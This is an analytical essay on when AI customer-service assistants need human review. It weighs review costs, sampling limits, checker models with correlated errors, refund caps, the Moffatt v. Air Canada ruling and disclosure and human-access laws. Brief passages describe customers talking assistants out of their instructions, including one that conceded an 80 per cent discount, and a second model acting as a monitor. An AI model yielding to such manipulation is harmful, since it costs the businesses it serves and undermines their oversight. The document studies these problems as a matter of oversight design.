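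*LLM Performance Predictors* trains a second model to estimate the probability s that the first model is right, and sends a case to a person when s falls below a threshold. The best threshold depends on the stakes. Using the terms above, a person should check a conversation when (1 − s) × d × L exceeds r, which happens when s is below 87.5 per cent for a $20 loss and below 99.5 per cent for a $500 loss. A company that uses one threshold for every topic will review too many questions about opening hours or too few about refunds.

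*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that some errors aren't worth a reviewer's time because the reviewer can't fix them. It proposes ranking answers by how likely they are to be wrong, how much harm they would do, what a review costs and whether a person could correct them. In a test where reviewers could check a fifth of the answers, this method limited people's exposure to wrong answers about as well as ranking by risk alone. It did better on a second measure, but that advantage depended on assumptions about which types of error reviewers could fix.

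### Shared causes and uneven losses

The formula counts each caught error as one prevented loss, but when errors share a cause, catching one can prevent many. At $20 per error, the outdated page that caused 1,000 errors in a month's 100,000 conversations would cost $20,000 a month. Checking every conversation would cost $150,000 and prevent $12,000 in losses, so the formula doesn't justify it. But a reviewer could read 200 random conversations for $300 and have a 70 per cent chance of catching at least one of the errors. Correcting the page would then save the full $20,000 a month.

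Reviewing a small random sample can therefore be well worthwhile even when reviewing every answer is not. But the 70 per cent figure depends on the reviewer not checking answers against the same outdated page.

The calculation can also mislead when some errors cost far more than others. Say that 990 of the 1,000 errors cost $5 each, and the other ten, in which the assistant changes the bank account for a payout, cost $10,000 each. The average loss is about $105, so an average review prevents 63 cents of losses, and reviewing every conversation would cost more than it saves. But if only 2,000 of the 100,000 conversations involve a payout account, checking those costs $3,000 and prevents about $60,000 in losses. Checking the other 98,000 would cost $147,000 and prevent less than $3,000. The company gets the right answer by doing the calculation separately for each type of request.

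Past records may not contain the worst losses. An error that happens once every two years on average has about a 61 per cent chance of not happening in a given year, and after such a year the company might conclude that its errors cost $5 each. The formula also treats one loss of $1 million as equal to 50,000 losses of $20. A large bank could perhaps absorb either, but a small shop might not survive the $1 million loss, so the shop could reasonably spend more on prevention than the average loss would justify.

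### What it costs to show that an error is rare

A company that wants to stop checking for a serious error needs evidence that the error is rare, and it usually has to get that evidence by checking. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons use a simple rule: if a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

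The rule gives the highest error rate that is still plausible when a review finds no errors. If the error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. To show that an assistant makes a serious error in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, a company must therefore review about 30,000 conversations without finding one, which costs $45,000.

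The company will probably need more than 30,000 reviews. If reviewers catch only 60 per cent of serious errors, finding none is weaker evidence, and the company needs 50,000 reviews. A good assistant may also fail the test. One that makes a serious error in one conversation out of 20,000 has half the permitted error rate, but it has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 conversations without a serious error.

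The result also applies only to the assistant as tested, with the documents and tools it had at the time. Since a model that is better overall can still be worse at some requests, the company should repeat the test after any material change to the model, documents or tools. Four such changes a year would bring the cost to $180,000, even with perfect reviewers. A company with millions of conversations might accept this, but a shop with 2,000 a month would need 15 months to collect enough for the test, and the model, documents or tools would probably have changed by then.

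A company shouldn't put the 3/n limit directly into the cost formula. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a 95 per cent upper bound to be safe can backfire when a later decision depends on it. For example, 300 clean reviews give an upper limit of 1 per cent, which would justify checking every conversation if an error causes a $500 loss. But 1 per cent is close to the highest rate consistent with those reviews. If the company considered every error rate equally likely beforehand, its average estimate after the reviews would be about 0.33 per cent, and a review would prevent only about $0.99 in losses. The paper recommends using whatever else the company knows, such as how often an earlier version made the same error, and considering the whole range of plausible rates.

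Sampling can't establish the very low error rates that some industries demand. Rabanser and colleagues mention the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of 3/n, confirming that rate would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. A company could never review enough conversations to show that the worst errors are rare enough, so it has to make them impossible or limit the damage.

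### Whether companies hold people to a lower standard

Human representatives make mistakes too, and nobody checks all of their conversations. McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* reports that manual quality checks often cover less than 5 per cent of conversations, and Gartner's *Evaluate 100% of Service Interactions With Auto QA* puts the typical figure at 2 to 5 per cent. One could therefore object that if spot checks are enough for people, they should be enough for an assistant that makes fewer errors.

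Human error rates in customer service are rarely public, but government auditors have measured some. In 2004 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, made 420 test calls to a help line for Medicare, the health insurance programme mainly for older people. It got accurate answers to 61 per cent of the calls, inaccurate answers to 29 per cent and no answer to the rest.

More recent figures come from *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US tax agency, the IRS. Auditors listened to 200 recorded calls from 2025 and found that the representative gave inaccurate information in 14. If the calls are treated as a simple random sample, the error rate is 7 per cent, with a margin of error from about 4 to 11 per cent. Those 14 include calls in which the representative asked too few questions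 to understand the problem or transferred the caller to the wrong department. When long holds, rudeness and dropped calls are also counted, 52 of the 200 calls fell short.

Harder questions produced far worse results. In TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026), auditors visited IRS offices unannounced and asked one of three tax questions. Of the 61 visits in which they got full assistance, 28 (46 per cent) ended with a wrong answer, and 20 of those were about how to protect a share of a joint refund from a spouse's old debts. TIGTA didn't choose the visits at random, so that rate isn't an estimate for the whole agency. IRS rules required staff to use a tool that guides them through the right questions to the answer, but they didn't always use it.

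These figures show that people give wrong answers too, but not that assistants are more accurate, because nobody gave an assistant the same questions, and tax law is harder than most shops' return policies. The use of spot checks also doesn't prove that they are enough. At a 7 per cent error rate and the same illustrative costs, checking every human conversation would pay for itself if an error cost more than about $36. A tax call would take longer to review, which would raise that figure, but a wrong answer about a refund can easily cost a taxpayer hundreds of dollars. The IRS's own reviews kept finding the same problems between October 2020 and July 2025, so its checks weren't correcting them very well.

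An assistant may need different supervision from a human representative with the same error rate, because one fault in an assistant can reach every customer. But spot checks also reveal much more about an assistant. If a company reads 4 per cent of conversations, it reads 20 a month from a representative who has 500, and finding no errors in them is compatible with an error rate as high as 14 per cent. It reads 4,000 from an assistant that has 100,000, and finding no errors in those puts the limit below 0.1 per cent. The objection that equal error rates call for equal supervision is therefore a good reason not to check every routine answer from an assistant. It is a weaker reason not to check refunds and account changes, because companies often limit what their human staff can do alone there too.

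### Refund limits and confirmation steps

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an assistant's autonomy. A company can also reduce that autonomy to suit the assistant's reliability. If payment software blocks any refund above $50 that a representative hasn't approved, an error that could have cost $500 now costs at most $50, and the break-even error rate for full review rises from 0.5 to 5 per cent. An assistant that is wrong in 1 per cent of conversations would no longer need every refund checked.

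The limit has to cover totals as well as single payments. A customer may ask for ten refunds of $50, and a single fault could send $50 each to 1,000 customers before anybody noticed. A monthly cap per customer and a daily cap on the assistant's total payouts would limit both kinds of loss. None of these limits helps a customer whose valid claim the assistant refuses.

Confirmation steps let customers do some of the checking. Before changing a flight, the software can display the old date, the new date and the price, and wait for the customer to press a button. This should catch many errors that the customer can recognise, such as a flight on Friday instead of Saturday. It won't catch a fee that the customer doesn't know is wrong, and a customer who sees a refund of $400 instead of $40 has little reason to object. The software that makes the change should enforce the step, because a model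 told to ask first may not do so.

These controls are cheap because they run on every conversation without a person reading it, and they don't become less reliable when errors are rare. But someone has to know in advance which numbers to limit and which details to show.

### Checking by a second model

A second language model can check things that no fixed rule covers, such as whether a reply invents a policy. Meincke and Terwiesch (2025), in *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs*, accept having no formal checks when little is at stake, as with holiday suggestions. Otherwise, they say, a second model or a person can check the replies.

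A second model that checks the assistant's replies has an advantage when customers try to talk the assistant out of its instructions. The assistant has to follow many rules, whereas the checker may have only one, such as blocking any offer of a discount. Meincke and Terwiesch expect a customer who has fooled the assistant to find the checker much harder to fool. Checking delays the response, since the checker has to wait for the complete reply. They also suggest that a company could in theory chain many models to improve its answers.

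A chain of AI checkers catches more errors when the models make different mistakes. If there are 100 errors and each checker independently catches 80 per cent of those it sees, the first leaves 20 and the second leaves four. But if half of the original errors are ones that every model misses, the first checker leaves 60 and the second leaves 52, and adding more checkers cannot bring the total below 50.

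Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, from 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against the 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when their companies and designs differed. When one model marked another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

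The 60 per cent agreement rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't mean that a checker would miss 60 per cent of an assistant's errors. Checking a reply against a document may also be easier than answering from memory. The agreement rate is still a good reason not to multiply the models' error rates as if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about panels of models that judge other models' work. It found that greater accuracy doesn't necessarily make the judges' errors more independent, and proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to err together.

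Using a different type of software may not solve the problem either. *Jev-LiteMAS* uses Jev, a model built to make decisions rather than write text, to screen work before a language model reviews it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev with language models at marking work against set criteria. The language models also made nearly all of Jev's confident errors, and having one check the other brought only small gains. A second decision model from another supplier showed a similar pattern. Some of these "errors" may be cases where the human markers disagreed, so the overlap in real mistakes could be smaller.

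In customer service, two very different models can make the same mistake because they read the same outdated page. Giving the checker different information may therefore help more than choosing a different model. The checker could compare a promised refund with the payment record, or a quoted price with the price at the till. A company that sends a conversation to a person only when the two models disagree will miss the errors they share, so it should also have somebody read a random sample of the conversations on which they agree.

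## Reasons for human involvement that do not depend on accuracy

If an assistant never made a mistake, a review would prevent no losses, and the company would waste $1.50 on each review. The company might still have other reasons to involve a person, contrary to the fourth premise of the argument for dropping supervision. Somebody may have to be accountable for what the assistant tells customers, or the law may entitle customers to speak to a person. Some customers need an exception to the rules, some want to complain about the assistant, and some don't want to talk to software.

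### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

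Moffatt also phoned the airline that day. A representative said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all amounts are Canadian), but there is no evidence that they mentioned the rule about later claims. Moffatt bought tickets for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the discount on 17 November.

Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails for months. In February 2023, he sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer to the airline, and a representative admitted that it contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still wouldn't refund the difference, so Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal without a lawyer. AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* describes the tribunal as an online quasi-judicial body for certain claims of up to $5,000.

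Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and said it amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. News reports often attribute that wording, which is his, to the airline. Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it appeared on a static page or in a chat.

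The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, and Moffatt had to establish five things:

- The airline owed its customer a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

Rivers found for Moffatt on all five. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was one click away, but it couldn't explain why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another. It also relied on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy of them. On 14 February 2024, Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

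### What liability requires of a company

A small claims decision like this doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal very little evidence and didn't even say what kind of software it used. Rivers therefore had no need to work out what reasonable care for a chatbot would involve. His decision doesn't require a person to read the chatbot's answers.

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent errors by the most cost-effective method. In the cost formula, it raises L, the loss from an error that nobody catches. Correcting one sentence about bereavement fares would have protected Moffatt and everyone else who asked the same question. Having a representative approve each reply might also have prevented the error, but it wouldn't have shifted responsibility away from the company, since a company is normally just as responsible for what its staff tell customers.

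Keeping someone accountable for an AI assistant doesn't require a person to watch its conversations. Even if software can't be accountable, the company already is, and a manager can answer for the assistant as they would for a website. If the assistant never misinformed anyone, there would be no misrepresentation to answer for.

Liability does give companies a reason for one modest kind of supervision, which is to review a sample of conversations regularly and correct any errors. Moffatt's claim depended on reasonable care, so a company that does this should be better able to defend itself. But this reason weakens as errors become rarer, because the purpose of the review is still to find them.

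### Disclosure, access and review

Some laws on customer service software apply no matter how accurate the software is. A company may have to tell customers that they are dealing with software, let them reach a person, or have a person reconsider a decision. News reports often treat these different duties as the same.

| Rule | Status at the end of 2026 | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Has applied since 2 August 2026 | Disclosure |
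| EU AI Act, human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | People able to oversee high-risk systems |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Has applied since May 2018 | Review of certain automated decisions on request |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | In force, with a deadline of 28 December 2026 for companies to adapt | Access to a person |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | A bill, with no recorded progress since it went to committee | Disclosure and access to a person in the US |

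The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places its disclosure duty on the "provider", the company that offers an AI system under its own name. Mondaq's *Using AI In Your Business?* explains that if a retailer buys a chatbot, the software company that sells it is the provider. A retailer that builds its own chatbot is itself a provider. The chatbot has to identify itself as AI in its opening message, and a label such as "your assistant" isn't clear enough.

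Providers can leave out the notice if it is obvious that the customer is dealing with AI. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its guidelines, and Mondaq's *Is It A Bot?* lists helpdesk chatbots among the systems that do need a notice. The guidelines aren't binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rule. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*.

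Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't give customers who learn they are talking to AI the right to talk to a person instead. It does give companies a reason to keep people involved, because they don't have to mention AI if the software only helps a representative who gives the final answer, for example by drafting replies for approval. That reason is weak unless the notice drives customers away, since adding one line costs almost nothing.

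Supervision can also create its own disclosure duty. Under the same article, a company that uses software to judge callers' moods from their voices and route their calls must tell them it does so. A system that flags frustrated customers would probably require the same notice if it analyzed the voices of callers in Europe.

The AI Act's rule on human oversight comes much closer to supervision, because it requires that people be able to monitor the system, recognise when it goes wrong, and override or stop it. But the rule covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. An assistant that answers questions about parcels isn't in that class, though one that decided who got a loan probably would be. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules in areas that include creditworthiness and insurance pricing, according to the design agency Ergomania. The law firm Ropes & Gray says the same amendments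 left the disclosure duties largely unchanged. Article 50 doesn't require a handover to a person, although Ergomania lists one among the things companies needed by August 2026.

### A person to review a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

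Most decisions a service assistant makes are too minor to qualify. Refusing a refund for a kettle probably has no significant effect in this sense, but refusing a loan or cancelling someone's insurance probably does. Often the assistant doesn't make the decision either. Klarna's assistant can explain why the company refused a customer a service, but the customer's right would apply to the refusal, whichever software produced it.

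When software rejects a customer's loan application, the customer has the right to ask a person to review the decision, even if it was correct. If the assistant made the decision, this review counts as supervision because the person can overturn it. But reviewers see only the decisions that customers contest, and a company with a very accurate assistant might need only a few reviewers.

### Spain's right to reach a person

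Spain has gone further than most countries in guaranteeing customers access to a person. *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, official state gazette, 2025) covers basic services such as electricity, water, transport and post. It also covers any consumer business with at least 250 workers, annual turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Banks and telecom companies follow the rules for their own sectors first, and this law applies to whatever those rules don't cover.

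The law took effect on 28 December 2025, and KPMG (2026) confirms that companies have twelve months to adapt. The law's preamble mentions six months, but the provision that sets the period gives twelve. In October, *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención* (Salvador, 2026) still gave 28 December as the deadline. *El Gobierno lo hace oficial* (Mora, 2026) reports fines of up to a million euros.

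Under Article 8, a customer can ask for a person from the main menu and at any later point in a conversation with a chatbot. The person has to answer in real time, and companies must meet 95 per cent of these requests within three minutes on average. Infobae's *Ya es oficial* (2026) explains that companies can keep their virtual assistants as long as they aren't the customer's only option. The headline of Telecinco's *Atender llamadas en menos de tres minutos y prohibir contestadores automáticos* (2026) wrongly suggests that the law prohibits AI in customer service.

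This gives companies a reason to employ representatives however good their assistants are. Suppose a company gets 100,000 calls a month, its assistant never makes a mistake, and 5 per cent of callers ask for a person anyway. If each of those calls takes 10 minutes and each representative spends 100 hours a month on calls, the company needs about eight representatives, plus extra staff for busy periods. According to Telecinco, the trade association DigitalES objected that the three-minute rule would force thousands of companies to make their call centres too large, and compared the rule to the legal standard for the 112 emergency line.

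None of those eight people has to supervise the assistant. The law requires a representative to answer, but not to read what the assistant told the customer or check whether it was right. A dissatisfied customer can also ask for a "supervisor", but in Article 8 that means a person senior to the representative. Companies must measure their service quality every year and hire an outside auditor to check the measurements, but the quality standards cover matters such as waiting times, languages and reasoned replies, and don't limit wrong answers.

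The law is also partly a response to poor service. Its preamble cites customers who have to call repeatedly and untrained staff who give them contradictory information. An accurate assistant might solve these problems better than a person would, and a future parliament might relax the rule if assistants improved enough. But the preamble also mentions people with weaker digital skills, who are more often old, poor or from small towns. They may have trouble using an assistant even when all its answers are correct.

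### The American proposal

The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) would require a company that uses AI in customer service to disclose it at the start of each conversation and, on request, immediately transfer the customer to a person in the United States. The company would also have to certify to the Federal Trade Commission each year whether it had complied. The bill has no exception like the EU's for software that only helps a representative, so it might require a notice even when a person approves every reply.

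Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the bill in July 2025. wtfvote.us' *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* lists the bill's referral to a Senate committee that same day as the last action. A matching bill followed in the House of Representatives in August 2025, and congress.wiki lists no progress after that. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

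Senator Gallego's office presented the bill as protecting access to customer service and preserving American jobs. The goal of preserving jobs doesn't depend on AI assistants making errors. More accurate assistants would put more of those jobs at risk, so this reason for requiring people would get stronger as models improved. However, it only supports employing representatives, who could spend all their time answering calls without supervising an AI assistant.

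*The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that industry analysts think the bill could create more problems than it solves. One difficulty is the word "immediately", because a small shop whose chatbot answers questions at three in the morning would need to have a representative on duty then or switch the chatbot off. If the shop switched it off, customers who were happy with the chatbot would get no answer until the morning.

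### Exceptions to the rules

An accurate assistant applies the company's rules correctly, but sometimes the rules themselves hurt the customer. An error-free chatbot would have told Moffatt that Air Canada accepted no claims for its bereavement discount after travel. Someone who booked in a hurry after a death and heard about the discount a week later would be correctly refused. A representative with enough authority could pay anyway. Air Canada told the tribunal that it had given Moffatt a $200 coupon as a gesture of goodwill, although Moffatt said they hadn't accepted it.

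Judgment such as waiving a fee out of sympathy earns no credit on benchmarks. An assistant that did this on τ-bench would fail the task.

A company could give its assistant some discretion, such as a budget of $100 a year per customer for late claims after a bereavement or a hospital stay. But customers would soon learn which stories worked, because an assistant that accepts a story once will probably accept it from everyone who tells it, as with the shop chatbot that conceded an 80 per cent discount. A spending cap would limit the losses, though, and human discretion can be unfair too, since the outcome can depend on which employee answers and how well the customer argues. Companies also differ in how much discretion they want to offer, and the CFPB suggested that some may even prefer software because it waives fewer fees.

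Small, familiar exceptions are therefore a poor reason to insist on a person. A better reason is a situation that nobody at the company has considered, such as a flood that cuts off half the addresses on a delivery route. The assistant has no correct answer to give until someone decides what the company owes its customers. The person who decides is making the rule that the assistant will apply next time, not supervising it. The representative who issued the 400-dollar refund because the software lacked permission wasn't supervising it either.

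### Complaints about the assistant

A customer who thinks the assistant is wrong has little reason to believe it when it says it is right. Moffatt's complaint reached a person, who confirmed the error and passed it on for correction. Even if an assistant never made mistakes, neither the customer nor the company could be sure of that unless somebody independent looked into the complaints. Handling complaints is therefore partly tied to accuracy, because it is one way a company finds out how accurate its assistant is.

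The person who hears a complaint can be useful without being more accurate than the software. Rivers made two arithmetic mistakes, each of which took $10 off Moffatt's damages. The tickets cost $1,640.36 in total, not $1,630.36, and by the decision's own figures, the outbound flight should have cost $464.23 at the reduced fare, not $474.23. Moffatt had correctly calculated the difference between the full price and two $380 fares as $880.36, but Rivers changed it to $870.36. The tribunal still gave Moffatt a decision by someone who didn't work for Air Canada and could order it to pay.

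A company's own complaints staff don't have that independence, so it is easier to argue that software could do their job. Under Spain's law, a company that rejects a complaint must answer every point the customer raised and give precise reasons, not a generic reply. A second model with access to the account records and current policy might do this better than a tired representative, and the law's article on replies doesn't require a person to write them. But if the two models shared an error, the customer would get the same wrong answer again, with a better explanation. A company could reduce this risk by letting customers take a rejected complaint to a person, which is a form of supervision, though a much smaller one than watching every conversation.

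### Customers who want a person

CBS News' *New bill aims to protect American call center jobs* reports that roughly 70 per cent of Americans find automated phone systems frustrating compared with human representatives. It gives no details of who was surveyed or what they were asked. Many of them were presumably thinking of phone menus that couldn't help them, so the figure doesn't show how they would feel about an assistant that solved the problem.

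Customers may want to talk to a person because they expect a person to solve the problem better. That preference should fade as assistants improve and customers notice. But customers may also value talking to a person for its own sake, for instance after a death in the family, and they would still want that even if the assistant were perfect.

In a fair test, a company could send customers identical replies with identical results, telling a random half that a person wrote them and the other half that software did. Any difference in ratings would then come from the label alone. Since half the labels would be false, the company would have to get consent first and explain afterwards, and in Europe it couldn't conceal an AI assistant at all. A more practical test would be to let customers choose between an assistant now and a person in ten minutes, and count how many wait.

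The Alibaba experiment gives more direct evidence than a general survey, because customers served only by the assistant gave lower ratings than similar customers served by people, but didn't contact the company again any more often. They may have preferred people, or they may have disliked the assistant's manner, which a better model might fix. But at the American software company, satisfaction didn't change when representatives began to use replies drafted by software. Those customers may not have minded the software's wording as long as a person was in charge of the conversation, or they may not have known about it.

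If customers continue to prefer talking to people, that would be a reason to offer those conversations. Having staff read an assistant's transcripts would not satisfy that preference. The preference could also be strong for some requests and absent for others, since few people are likely to want a conversation about a forgotten password.

Spain may soon provide better evidence. Companies there must prove that they obey the law, so they will need records of how often customers ask for a person and how long they wait. A simple count of these requests would include both customers who prefer people and customers whose problem the assistant failed to solve. But a company could separately count requests made before the assistant's first answer, since those can't be a reaction to a bad one.
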